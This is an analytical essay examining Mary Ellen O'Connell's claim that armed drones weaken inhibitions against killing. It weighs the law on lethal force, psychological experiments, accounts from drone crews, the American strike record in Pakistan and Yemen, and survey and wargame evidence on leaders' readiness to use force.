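# Mary Ellen O'Connell's argument that armed drones lower restraint on killing

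## What the essay claims and the legal standard behind it

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries weapons but no crew and that operators fly remotely, sometimes from another continent. The United States began launching missiles from drones in Afghanistan in October 2001, and over the next decade it did the same in Iraq, Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia. Many of these strikes were targeted killings, in which a state plans the death of a chosen person it does not hold in custody. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at the University of Notre Dame, thought that most of the killing outside real battlefields was illegal. She also thought that drones themselves were part of the reason American leaders of both parties had been so willing to do it.

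O'Connell works on the law of the use of force. She chaired the International Law Association's committee on that subject and has taught military professionals for the US Department of Defense. Newswise's *The Future of US Drone Policy* calls her a "longtime outspoken critic" of drone strikes. In *Seductive Drones*, O'Connell (2011) warns that the mere existence of unmanned combat vehicles, her broader term for armed drones and similar vehicles, may be weakening inhibitions against killing.

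The essay appeared in a special edition of the *Journal of Law, Information and Science* on the law of unmanned vehicles. It was probably a comment on an older article, "The Laws of Man over Vehicles Unmanned", which Brendan Gogarty and Meredith Hagger had published in the same journal in 2008. Gogarty, in *Unmanned Vehicles, Surveillance Saturation and Prisons of the Mind*, his own comment for the edition, calls the 2008 article its "précis", and another contributor, Davis (2011), in *The (common) law of man over (civilian) vehicles unmanned*, played on its title. Notre Dame's repository lists O'Connell's piece as a "Response or Comment". Her abstract does not mention Gogarty and Hagger, though, and the argument in it stands without them. It runs in four steps:

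1. Killing at a distance with an unmanned vehicle may lower the operator's inhibition against killing. O'Connell cites psychological studies for this.
2. Over ten years, US presidents used military force in places where they would probably not have used it before such vehicles existed.
3. A growing number of international lawyers defend the results. They argue that a state may kill terrorism suspects wherever it finds them, or at least in "weak states".
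4. International law sets a high bar to lethal force. The bar comes from just war doctrine, so it is a moral standard as well as a legal one.

O'Connell's claims about operators and presidents are about cause and effect, so psychologists and historians can test them. Her claim about the legal bar for killing explains why lower inhibitions would be bad. If the law allowed a state to kill any terrorism suspect anywhere, a president who found drones easy to use would only be doing something lawful more often. Her confidence increases within the abstract. Near the start she writes that drones "may well be lowering the inhibitions to kill", but a few lines later she writes that the evidence "indicates" that their availability does lower the barriers.

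### The rules on lethal force

O'Connell (2010) gives the fullest account of the legal standard in *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones*, a case study of American strikes in Pakistan. Two bodies of law matter most. The law on resort to force (*jus ad bellum*) determines when a state may use military force, and the law of armed conflict (*jus in bello*) governs how it may fight once an armed conflict exists. Human rights law applies throughout, and outside armed conflict it determines when killing is lawful.

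Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. O'Connell reads the ban as covering all force above a bare minimum, which plainly includes a missile but probably not a single shot across a border. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to maintain or restore international peace, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In Resolution 1368, the Council recognised a right of self-defence after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but it did not authorise force against any particular state. So the American case had to rest on self-defence or on an invitation from the government concerned.

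O'Connell reads self-defence narrowly, following the International Court of Justice. The attack must be grave, and in the *Nicaragua* case of 1986 the court held that low-level shipments of weapons did not qualify. The state whose territory the defender strikes must also be legally responsible for the attack. Her main authority for this is *Congo v. Uganda* (2005). Armed groups based in Congo had raided Uganda for years, and Uganda sent troops over the border after them. Congo did not control the groups, and the court found that Uganda had violated Article 2(4). Few terrorist groups act for the state they are based in, so this requirement excludes most military replies to terrorism. Others are excluded because of their timing, since a plot is not yet an attack and force used long after an attack is unlawful reprisal.

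A state that meets these conditions must still show necessity and proportionality. Force is necessary only if nothing less will achieve the lawful purpose, and O'Connell adds that it must have a reasonable prospect of success. Proportionality forbids civilian losses out of scale with the objective. The prospect-of-success condition makes her verdict depend partly on whether strikes weaken militant groups, which is disputed. She relied on counter-terrorism specialists such as David Kilcullen, who thought the strikes in Pakistan were rallying people to the extremists. A reader who disagrees about the strikes' effects could accept her legal rule and still find them necessary.

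The rules that govern a particular killing depend on whether there is an armed conflict. To define one, O'Connell (2010), in *The International Law of Drones*, relied on the committee she chaired, whose eighteen experts spent five years examining hundreds of violent situations since 1945. They found that an armed conflict requires at least organised armed groups and fighting of some intensity between them. Under this test, a government cannot create an armed conflict by declaring one.

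Where those conditions are not met, the police standard applies. Officers may use lethal force when they need it immediately to save a life, and the UN's Basic Principles on firearms permit intentional killing only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The same rule applies to soldiers doing police work. O'Connell's example is the rescue of Richard Phillips, a ship's captain whom Somali pirates held hostage in April 2009. After the officer in charge judged Phillips's life to be in immediate danger, US Navy snipers shot three pirates, a rescue that would have been impossible with a missile.

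O'Connell objects to missiles mainly because of their blast. In *Drones under International Law*, her side of a debate with the law professor Kenneth Anderson, O'Connell (2010) points out that police do not use rocket launchers or bombers even against very dangerous criminals. Battlefield law allows some bystander deaths if they are not excessive against the military gain. Police law does not, so police may not use a weapon that is likely to kill the people standing next to the suspect. By this reasoning, police might lawfully use a drone armed with a rifle, a possibility O'Connell leaves open in *The International Law of Drones*. A footnote in her Pakistan study makes a stricter argument, that police must be able to give a warning and an operator cannot give one from a drone. The two arguments lead to different conclusions about drones with smaller weapons, but both rule out police use of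 the Hellfire missiles that American drones carried.

### One suspect in two places

Suppose a man commands fighters in an armed militant group in a valley in Afghanistan in 2010, where the group is fighting the Afghan army and the foreign troops that the Afghan government has invited in. Because he is taking part in an armed conflict, an American operator may kill him with a missile, without warning and without first trying to arrest him. The operator must still take feasible precautions to spare civilians, treat the man as a civilian if there is real doubt about who he is, and hold fire if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. O'Connell does not object to using a drone here, and she allows that its camera may make more precise attacks possible than other launch methods.

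Now he crosses two borders and rents a house in a country at peace. His past and intentions are the same, but no organised groups are fighting around him, so on her reading he has become a criminal suspect. Local police may arrest him, or shoot him if he is about to kill someone and they cannot stop him with less force. They may not fire a missile into the house while he sleeps, and the local government cannot give the United States permission to do so, because a government can only consent to what it could lawfully do itself.

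The closest real case to this is the strike of 3 November 2002 in Yemen, when the CIA fired on a passenger vehicle and killed all six people in it. O'Connell recounts that the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing called it "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The United States, applying a different body of law, answered that it had acted properly under the law of armed conflict.

### Realism, just war and the charge against the lawyers

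O'Connell considers the legal standard perfectly clear, and in *Seductive Drones* she attributes governments' disregard for it partly to Realism, the theory that power, above all military power, is what matters most between states. Within Realism, she writes, killing is acceptable as a way to send a message of strength. She adds that policy makers who are not Realists may simply believe that force suppresses terrorism, which she thinks the record does not support.

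O'Connell contrasts this with a law rooted in religion and philosophy. *Banning Autonomous Killing* traces the modern rules to Augustine and Aquinas, and through Augustine to Aristotle and Cicero. In this tradition, peace is the normal state of affairs, and only the need to restore it justifies violence. Necessity is therefore central to her account, which allows a person to take life only to protect life.

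The contrast is less clear than it looks. In a note to the same chapter, O'Connell cites the theologian David Hollenbach, who describes how the just war tradition moved from presuming that war is sinful to presuming that it is just when a legitimate authority wages it. Both of them side with the older presumption, but the later one is also part of the tradition. The American government, too, defended its strikes in the language of just war rather than of power. In May 2013 President Obama said the campaign was just and was fought proportionately, as a last resort and in self-defence. On the face of it, he and O'Connell disagreed about whether the facts met the standard.

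O'Connell also charges that lawyers made their arguments to fit decisions already taken. The timing gives this some support. According to O'Connell, the United States made no public statement on the legality of its drone use in Pakistan between 2004 and 2009, and the State Department's Legal Adviser first addressed the matter, briefly, in March 2010, when the strikes had been going on for nearly six years. In *Drone Technology and the Trump Doctrine*, O'Connell and Boyd (2017) generalize from this sequence, arguing that having a way to kill at little risk creates pressure to use it, and that using it then creates a demand for justification.

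But the public defence may have come late only because the programme was secret, and officials may have had the same legal advice from the start. The government had invoked the law of armed conflict over Yemen before the first strike in Pakistan. O'Connell herself writes in the Pakistan study that American politicians and academics have "chafed" against limits on force since at least the 1960s, and especially since the end of the Cold War. Drones may have given that impatience a new outlet, but they can't have started it. Even if officials made the legal argument for convenience, it may still be correct, so it needs an answer on its merits.

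### The American reply

Harold Koh, the Legal Adviser who spoke in March 2010, told the American Society of International Law that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and also invoked the country's inherent right of self-defence. If he was right, the man in the rented house is still an enemy fighter, and the police standard does not protect him. Anderson argued similarly in the debate, suggesting that the conflict that began in Afghanistan may have spread elsewhere and that no rule confines self-defence to a particular location.

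The legal texts support this position more than O'Connell's tone suggests. Article 51 requires an armed attack against a UN member but doesn't say the attacker must be a state. The Security Council referred to self-defence after al-Qaeda's attacks in September 2001. O'Connell acknowledges that in *Congo v. Uganda* the court left undecided what follows from "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". The raids on Uganda had killed dozens of people. She expects that a court might assess state responsibility differently if a group killed hundreds or thousands, since the host state would then have either consented to the group's presence or lost control of the territory.

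In reply to Koh and Anderson, O'Connell argues that an armed conflict exists where people are fighting and does not extend to wherever a participant goes after leaving. She dates the end of self-defence in Afghanistan to 2002, when an Afghan assembly chose a new leadership. After that, in her view, the Americans were there by invitation.

The second American justification is Pakistan's consent, and the dispute over it is more about facts than law. Pakistan's army was in open combat with Taliban groups from the spring of 2009, so under O'Connell's own rules Pakistan could then have invited the United States to join the fighting. She objects that it never did so openly. Pakistan's president protested at some strikes, while its military or intelligence services reportedly helped with others. She thinks even express consent would not have justified strikes before 2009, because Pakistan had no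 armed conflict of its own for the United States to join.

The third ground is the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which holds that a state may strike a dangerous group abroad if the host government will not or cannot deal with it. Koh listed other states' willingness and ability to suppress a threat among the considerations for targeting. O'Connell replies that international law has no rule about a government's "capacity", and that anyone who claims a right to bomb Yemen or Somalia must claim the same right against Germany or Canada. A defender of the doctrine can fairly answer that German police would arrest the suspect, so force in Germany would fail the test of necessity, which O'Connell herself insists on. But the defender still has to explain *Congo v. Uganda*, where Congo's inability to act gave Uganda no right to cross the border.

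The disagreement comes down to whether a large attack by a group with no state behind it gives the attacked state a right to use force in self-defence on the territory of a state that did not send the group, and whether an armed conflict extends to fighters who leave the war zone. Most international lawyers seem to have leaned towards O'Connell's view in 2010. Anderson, whom she quotes, conceded that "the international law community does not accept targeted killings even against al Qaeda".

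Even if O'Connell is right on every point of law, it does not follow that drones caused the breaches. By her own account, what matters legally is the missile rather than the drone's lack of a pilot, so a missile fired from a crewed jet in the same place would be just as unlawful. O'Connell and Boyd also condemn two attacks that were not drone strikes, a commando raid on a Yemeni village in January 2017 and a salvo of 59 cruise missiles against Syria that April. They suggest that Americans, having grown comfortable with killing by remote control, became more willing to use other means as well. That may be so, but it is a claim about what presidents and operators would have done without drones, and the UN Charter is not evidence for or against it.

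## Whether distance makes operators readier to kill

O'Connell's only claim about operators in her abstract is that killing at a distance "may lower the inhibition to kill", and she does not name the psychological studies she relies on. She later made the point without the "may" in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, writing that it was "already proving too easy to kill with robots" and citing only her own earlier essay.

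O'Connell's evidence in 2011 was probably indirect. In 2017 Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, and his colleagues published what they called the first experimental evidence that remoteness can increase killing, according to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*. If they were right, nobody had tested O'Connell's claim directly when she made it. Older work had addressed related questions. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (Petras, ten Oever and Jansma, 2016) cites Stanley Milgram's 1965 finding that people told to hurt someone as a punishment were less likely to obey when the victim was close. Dave Grossman's book *On Killing*, among other works, had discussed why soldiers find killing hard.

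### Distance, danger and detachment

A drone operator is far from the target and in no danger from it. Critics often add that the operator is emotionally detached. Each of these conditions could weaken inhibition against killing in its own way, and they do not always occur together. A sniper may see his victim's face from far away, while Second World War bomber crews could not see their victims and were in great danger themselves.

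Grossman ranked ways of killing by the distance between killer and victim, and argued that killing gets easier and less traumatic as that distance grows. Someone who shoots a prisoner at arm's length can hardly deny that the victim is human, or that he himself is responsible for the death. Bomber crews understood what they were doing to civilians, but their height above the target let them deny it emotionally. In a book on military robots, Jai Galliott later added a "drone range" beyond that of the bombers, where he thought killing would be easiest.

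Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, objects that distance made killing easier in Grossman's cases only because the killers perceived less, whereas a drone's camera shows its operator a great deal. If he is right, a lot depends on which weapon a drone is compared with. A drone operator is remote compared with a rifleman, but the usual alternative to a drone strike is a crewed jet or a cruise missile, and the operator may well see more of the person about to die than the jet's crew or the people who launch the missile.

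The absence of danger could make operators either more or less ready to kill. Someone who may be shot in return has a selfish reason not to start a fight, which an operator in Nevada lacks. But frightened soldiers also kill people they should have spared. Enemark cites Marcus Schulzke's argument that operators, who never have to defend themselves, can safely follow much stricter rules about when to fire. Enemark adds that soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill because they risked being killed, so an operator who risks nothing may feel less entitled. He quotes a former sniper, Frank Crozier, who wrote in 1937 of killing defenceless men: "The game was dirty. I had to give it up."

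People who compare drone warfare to a video game usually worry that an operator who sees only figures on a screen will become detached and stop taking their deaths seriously. In June 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that killings ordered far from the battlefield could lead to a "Playstation" mentality, as Reuters reported in *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010).

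Albert Bandura, a psychologist who studied how people suspend their own moral standards, described other ways of reaching the same state. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017), he points to slang such as "jackpot" for a successful strike, and to a chain of command in which everyone can pass responsibility upwards. Neither requires distance, since the crew of a jet directly above the target could use the same slang and answer to the same superiors.

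### Experiments on remote killing

Rutchick's team asked 317 undergraduates to try out a machine that they believed killed insects, though it was fake and harmed nothing. Each student had ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and was told to kill at least two and as many more as they liked. Some sat two feet from the machine. Others saw and heard it over a video link from a different room, and the researchers told half of these that it was in a laboratory on the other side of the country. Students in the same room as the machine chose to kill fewer ladybugs than the remote students did, but there was no significant difference between the remote students who believed it was across the country and those who did not. This fits poorly with a scale like Grossman's, on which killing should get easier as distance increases. The researchers concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical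 distance.

A later version of the experiment had a weaker result. In *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (2026), Katz, McManus and colleagues, including Rutchick, analysed data from 205 students. Those beside the machine killed an average of about 6.4 of the ten ladybugs and those in another room about 7.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The remote students did feel less bad about it, scoring 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion against 5.91 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The 2017 experiment had found a significant difference in killing but none in emotion.

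The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because each effect ran in the same direction in both. Katz and colleagues also chose their sample to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. They observed a difference in killing of 0.18, so their study can't rule out a small effect.

Katz and colleagues also report an indirect effect, in which remoteness reduced bad feelings and so led to more killing. This finding deserves less weight because the students rated their feelings after they had finished, and the researchers accept that the order of events is unclear. Bad feelings may have made some students stop early, but students who had killed a lot may have played down how much it bothered them.

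Petras and colleagues tested whether distance affects brain activity. Fifteen people played a game in which they had to shoot soldiers and spare civilians, whom they saw either from about two metres away or from above and farther off. Another fifteen saw the same figures but only had to spot the soldiers. The shooters were no faster or more accurate at one distance than at the other. Their brain recordings showed signs of lower attention and arousal in the view from above, which the researchers took as a sign of weaker moral engagement. These signs did not appear in the people who only spotted soldiers. But the signal the researchers had mainly planned to use to measure inner conflict varied with distance in both groups, so it may have reflected how the figures looked rather than reluctance to shoot.

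The ladybug experiments can separate the effect of distance from that of danger, which studies of soldiers can't, because none of the students was in danger and the researchers decided at random who sat where. The results suggest that working through a screen dulls unpleasant feelings about killing and perhaps makes people do slightly more of it.

The inhibition was mild, though. Only four of the 219 students recruited for the 2026 study backed out after hearing about the task or seeing the machine. The students were also untrained, were free to stop after two insects, and had no enemy to fear or comrades to protect. They did not watch the ladybugs for days before killing them, as drone crews sometimes do with people, and Katz and colleagues themselves suggest that long surveillance may change how an operator sees an enemy. So we can infer almost nothing about soldiers from the size of the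 effect, and even its direction could differ for them.

### What drone crews report

In *Distance in War*, Lieutenant Colonel Campo reports on interviews with more than a hundred American crew members who had killed people using Predator and Reaper drones. Nearly three-quarters remembered an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third remembered negative emotions. Many had mixed feelings, typically satisfaction at protecting troops on the ground and distress at taking a life. All the interviewees rejected the comparison with video games.

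Other crew members' accounts mostly agree. Grayson (2014), in *Drones and Video Games*, quotes the memoir of Matthew Martin, a Predator pilot who found the work "almost like playing the computer game Civilization", except that the consequences were real. Martin also described his crew watching in horrified silence as a man they had hit was dying. Grayson thinks critics misunderstand games as well as drones, since a good game draws players in and makes them care what happens.

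Drone crews see their targets closely, which is the main reason to doubt that they are detached. Before a targeted killing they may watch a man's ordinary life for hours or days, and afterwards they look at the body. Enemark quotes Brandon Bryant, who operated the camera and targeting laser on American drones, describing a man whose leg a missile had blown off. On the infrared screen Bryant could see the blood cooling as it spread. "I watched him become the same color as the ground", he said. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews, describes this close view as "re-humanising" the target. Crews have less time to watch when they are supporting troops under fire, so the effect is probably strongest in the planned killings away from battlefields that O'Connell most objected to.

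Campo's results are good evidence against the cruder versions of the PlayStation argument, but he had flown drones himself and did the research with the air force's support, and his interviewees had good reason to present themselves as serious professionals. He also had no comparison group, and says he can't tell whether drone crews are more or less affected than snipers or the pilots of crewed aircraft. He accepts that distance may weaken crews' reactions. O'Connell claims that inhibition is lower with drones, which could be true even if crews still feel considerable inhibition.

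Reported rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) are lower among drone operators than among deployed troops. Enemark cites a study of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, of whom 4.3 per cent had symptoms, against 10 to 18 per cent of personnel returning from deployment. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, give a rate of 8.2 per cent within two years for the US Army's drone operators. Even if people who suffer less from killing are readier to do it, these figures are weak support for O'Connell, because the deployed troops had also had people trying to kill them, and fear for one's own life is a central cause of PTSD. Other pilots are a fairer comparison. Enemark cites a study covering 2003 to 2011 in which drone crews had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq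 or Afghanistan.

The figures may also be too low. Xue and colleagues warn that operators may hide their symptoms, or may fall outside the diagnosis because nobody threatened them directly. General stress is even harder to interpret. Campo cites a 2011 air force study that found emotional exhaustion in 14 to 26 per cent of crew members, mainly because of shift work and long hours. Bandura is sceptical of explanations based on workload and thinks the carnage on the screen is a more likely cause.

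Moral injury, the guilt or shame of having done something one believes to be wrong, is closer to what O'Connell was writing about. A person can suffer it without having been afraid. Enemark argues that drone crews may be especially exposed to it, partly because many drive home to their families after each shift and are constantly reminded that killing is normally forbidden, but he does not try to measure it. Xue and colleagues report that crews who carry out strikes have more guilt and shame than those who only watch, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar. This suggests that the killing itself troubles them, as well as their working hours.

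### Distress, hesitation and orders

Feeling terrible after killing someone doesn't show that one hesitated beforehand. Bryant recalled that he and his colleagues followed five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until the men were asleep, and killed them. He later called this "cowardly murder", but his revulsion hadn't stopped him from taking part. Grayson draws on the historian Joanna Bourke's work on earlier wars, in which many soldiers killed people they fully recognised as human beings like themselves. If soldiers don't need to be detached to kill, the emotional engagement of drone crews is weaker evidence of restraint than Campo supposes.

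The distress that drone crews describe in interviews could also be partly exaggerated by memory. Several weeks after an insect-killing task, participants in a study by Choi, Mcmanus and colleagues (2017) remembered killing fewer insects than they had and feeling more troubled than they had been. Drone crews may not misremember in the same way.

Twenty-two of Campo's interviewees described being directed to strike when something felt wrong about the target or its surroundings. They looked further and then recommended or demanded a different course, and all believed that following the direction at once would almost certainly have harmed civilians or property. Another 4 per cent of the whole group disliked killing so much that they took steps to avoid it, half of them secretly. So inhibition survives in at least some crews. The interviews cannot show how often other crews had the same doubts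 and fired anyway, or whether pilots in cockpits would have held back more often. Settling that would require comparing how often drone crews and cockpit crews question or refuse similar orders.

Those orders also limit how much effect an operator's inhibition can have. A drone crew coordinates with the unit it is supporting and needs final permission before it fires; it does not seek out people to kill on its own initiative. One crew member told Campo, "If I had the choice, I would not strike", but added that he would do it if required, so his reluctance would not have changed the number of strikes.

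Milgram's experiment is a reason not to dismiss the operator claim entirely. His participants, like drone crews, were following instructions, and distance from the victim still made them more obedient. If drones have a similar effect, crews would probably query or delay fewer of the strikes they are told to carry out, and more bystanders would die as a result. But this would not explain why the United States began launching missiles in Yemen and Pakistan, because that decision belonged to presidents.

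## Whether drones make leaders readier to use force

O'Connell's claim about presidents rests on an idea older than drones. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) places it within a standard theory of war, in which each side weighs what it could gain by fighting against the lives and money it would lose. The more they would lose, the more peaceful settlements both sides would prefer to a war. Nuclear weapons greatly increased these potential losses, while drones reduce them, at least for a country whose enemy has no other easy way to hurt it.

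Drones reduce several of the risks and burdens of using force. They carry no pilot for the enemy to kill or capture. They need fewer large bases near the fighting, so the government owes fewer favours to allies. A leader who isn't risking pilots' lives also has less to explain at home. Peter Singer, who wrote a book on military robots, thought such a leader could skip "the kind of consensus building that is normally needed before a war". John Kaag and Sarah Kreps call the result a moral hazard, an insurance term for the way people take more risks when someone else bears the losses. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), notes that even the impression of lower risk may lower the threshold for force, the point at which a leader thinks the reasons for using force outweigh the reasons against it.

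### A worked illustration

In a hypothetical example, a leader has ten possible targets, which he values from 1 to 10. He strikes whenever a target's value outweighs the operation's drawbacks for him.

| | Crewed aircraft | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the leader | 8 | 3 |
| Targets worth striking | 9 and 10 | 4 to 10 |
| Operations | 2 | 7 |
| Bystander deaths per operation | 3 | 1 |
| Total bystander deaths | 6 | 7 |

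Suppose each drone strike kills a third as many bystanders as a crewed operation, but having drones leads a leader to attack five targets he would otherwise have left alone. More bystanders could then die in total, so evidence that drones are precise is not enough to show whether they save lives.

The result is sensitive to the numbers. If crewed aircraft cost the leader 4 instead of 8, he would have attacked six targets without drones and killed 18 bystanders, so drones would add one operation and save 11 lives. Much of the disagreement about O'Connell's claim is about the cost of the next best weapon.

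### The American record

Sources differ on when the first drone strike took place. Some count a missile fired on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the war in Afghanistan. Others start with February 2002, when the CIA killed three men near Khost. Walsh and Schulzke also date the use of armed drones against militants from 2002. The difference hardly matters for O'Connell's argument, because American jets and bombers were already attacking Afghanistan, so the president didn't need drones to make him willing to use force.

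The November 2002 drone strike in Yemen is better evidence for O'Connell's argument, because the United States was not fighting a war there. Even without armed drones, a president had attacked countries with which the United States was not at war. In 1998, President Clinton fired cruise missiles at targets in Sudan and Afghanistan after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies. But the CIA's target in Yemen was a moving car, which is hard to hit with a cruise missile launched from far away. Without a drone, President Bush would have had to send commandos or a jet, or leave the men to the Yemeni authorities. He might well have chosen to wait. As Walsh and Schulzke note, though, the United States later also used special forces, cruise missiles and crewed aircraft for targeted killings in Yemen, so drones were not indispensable there.

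Pakistan is the most important case because of its scale. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted about 50 drone strikes there under Bush and more than 370 under Obama. The alternatives were harder to use. When American commandos raided a Pakistani border village in September 2008, Pakistan protested furiously, and the raids largely stopped while the drone strikes continued. The United States did send a team deep into the country in May 2011, but that was to kill Osama bin Laden, who mattered far more to a president than the ordinary militants who died in most drone strikes. This roughly matches the pattern in the illustration, with crewed operations kept for the most important targets and drones used for many lesser ones. It is hard to believe that any president would have ordered hundreds of commando raids or jet attacks inside Pakistan.

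The timing of the strikes in Pakistan gives O'Connell's argument less support. They began in 2004 but became frequent only in 2008, when armed drones were no longer new. According to Walsh and Schulzke, Bush loosened the rules early that year. The Americans had previously needed to identify a target positively as a militant, but now they could also strike people whose behaviour fitted the "signature" of militants, such as armed men travelling in a convoy. Obama, who had promised to bring troops home from Iraq and Afghanistan, sharply increased the strikes in his first term. The growing supply of drones probably helped make strikes more frequent, but changing the rules on whom to kill was a decision that the technology did not require.

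Libya is often cited as the case where drones let a president avoid Congress. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not approved. In June 2011, after the 60 days had passed, the Obama administration argued that American operations in Libya were not hostilities because they involved no American ground troops, a low risk of American casualties, and no sustained exchanges of fire with Libyan forces. The administration was in effect using the safety of American personnel as a legal reason not to seek Congress's approval, much as Singer had feared.

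But the United States had entered the war in Libya in March with jets, bombers and cruise missiles, and armed drones joined only in April, so drones cannot explain the decision to intervene. Crewed American aircraft were still flying over Libya in June, and the administration's argument covered them too. Drones made the argument easier to believe because their crews were safe, but air superiority over a weak enemy might have been enough to support it without drones.

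The latest American campaign is even harder to interpret. In September 2025 US forces began destroying boats that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. O'Connell condemned the first attack as an unlawful killing outside armed conflict. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, mentions allegations of unlawful airstrikes on civilian vessels as an example of what can go wrong when a government uses force at a distance against targets the public can hardly see or check.

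However, press reports have named crewed gunships as well as Reaper drones among the attacking aircraft, and the government has often not said which aircraft made a particular attack. The campaign as a whole therefore can't count as evidence about drones. The boats posed little danger to pilots in any case. The strikes are consistent with O'Connell and Boyd's suggestion that remote killing made Americans more comfortable with other kinds of force, but also with the sceptical view that a president who wanted to sink the boats had no need of drones.

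### What surveys show about public support

Nobody can rerun these decisions without drones, so political scientists have turned to experiments, mostly on the public. For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) recruited 3,784 Americans online and gave each person one of twelve fictional news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Its purpose was to fight terrorists, stop mass killings, punish a state for threatening oil shipments, or save a government from violent overthrow.

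Readers supported drone attacks more than attacks by ground troops, whatever the purpose, and more than attacks by crewed aircraft, except in humanitarian interventions. The differences were small. Average support always lay between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove", and replacing ground troops with drones made about as much difference as the reader's sex. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones might create majority support when the public was closely divided, but would rarely make an unpopular war popular.

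In the experiments for their later book, drones' advantage over crewed aircraft mostly disappeared. A representative sample of 1,000 adults compared pairs of possible attacks, which differed at random in weapon, target, purpose, chance of success, likely harm to civilians and reaction abroad. People were less likely to choose an attack by ground troops than a drone strike, but their preferences between drones and crewed aircraft did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The risk to civilians and the chance of success affected their choices more than whether the attack used drones or troops.

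Walsh and Schulzke then gave a single story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen to another representative sample of 1,000 and to 1,202 people recruited online. In the representative sample, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28 per cent lower for ground troops than for drones. Again, neither group clearly preferred drones to crewed aircraft. Readers expected fewer American casualties when drones were used, but did not expect drones to succeed more often or kill fewer civilians. This suggests they preferred drones to troops because drones put fewer Americans at risk.

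These results are a problem for O'Connell's argument. If the public sees a jet as nearly as safe as a drone, then the political penalty a president faces at home for using the next best weapon is closer to 4 than to 8, and drones explain few additional strikes. This holds only where the enemy can't shoot down jets, which was true of most of the groups the United States has attacked with drones. The surveys also leave out consequences abroad. The capture of an American pilot in Pakistan would have caused a diplomatic crisis, but respondents reading about a fictional attack in Yemen had little reason to think about that risk.

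Walsh and Schulzke also tested the moral hazard argument. They told 1,147 people about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants, again with drones, jets or ground troops. Half of them read that there were good alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis, and half that the alternatives were unlikely to work. Good alternatives reduced support for all three kinds of attack. This counts against the idea that drones make force seem to have no drawbacks and so lead people to support it whether or not it is necessary. The reduction was slightly smaller for drones than for ground troops, so drones may still make people slightly less careful, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether that difference is real.

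Even the preference for drones over ground troops may result partly from the stories participants read. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones in conflicts where ground troops would be in particular danger, so someone who reads about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from someone who reads about an attack by troops. When McDonald and Walsh led participants in three new experiments to believe that the weather had determined whether the United States would use drones or troops, the difference in support disappeared.

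O'Connell's claim, however, is about presidents, who can misjudge the public. Charles Hyde thought the American public's aversion to casualties was a myth, but he found strong evidence that policymakers and senior officers believed in it. A president who overestimates the outcry over a dead pilot would value drones more than the surveys imply he should. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites studies which found that both US presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. These findings are closer to O'Connell's argument than the surveys of the public are.

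### More operations, less escalation

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT who also commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, agrees with O'Connell that drones encourage leaders to use force, but he disagrees with the common prediction that this leads to bigger wars. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

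Lin-Greenberg ran wargames with national security professionals to test whether the missing crew explains such differences. In each game, an enemy shot down an American military aircraft and the players had to plan a response. He randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew and kept the rest of the scenario the same across games with different players. He expected players who had lost a drone to be less angry and to see less need to weaken the enemy's forces. The results of the games and of a survey experiment with military officers supported this. President Trump gave a similar reason for his restraint after Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019: "We had nobody in the drone."

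*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) extends the argument with historical case studies. According to Schleusener's review, both superpowers sent unmanned aircraft on Cold War spying missions that would have been politically impossible with crews. Lin-Greenberg predicts "more but milder conflicts". The book's best-known counterfactual concerns the American pilot Gary Powers. The Soviet Union shot him down and captured him in 1960, which led to the cancellation of a summit. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if Powers's plane had been a drone.

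The wargames are better evidence about restraint than about readiness to use force, because they begin after someone has already sent the aircraft. The claim that leaders send drones where they would not send people therefore has to rest on the case studies. The restraint seen in the wargames also does not easily carry over to targeted killing, because Lin-Greenberg's players had lost a machine, while a country hit by a drone strike has lost people and has reason to be angry. Even if drones make conflicts milder, that does little to answer O'Connell's objection, since she judges each killing separately. She would consider seven small unlawful strikes worse than two, even if none of them started a war.

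### Technology, doctrine and justified force

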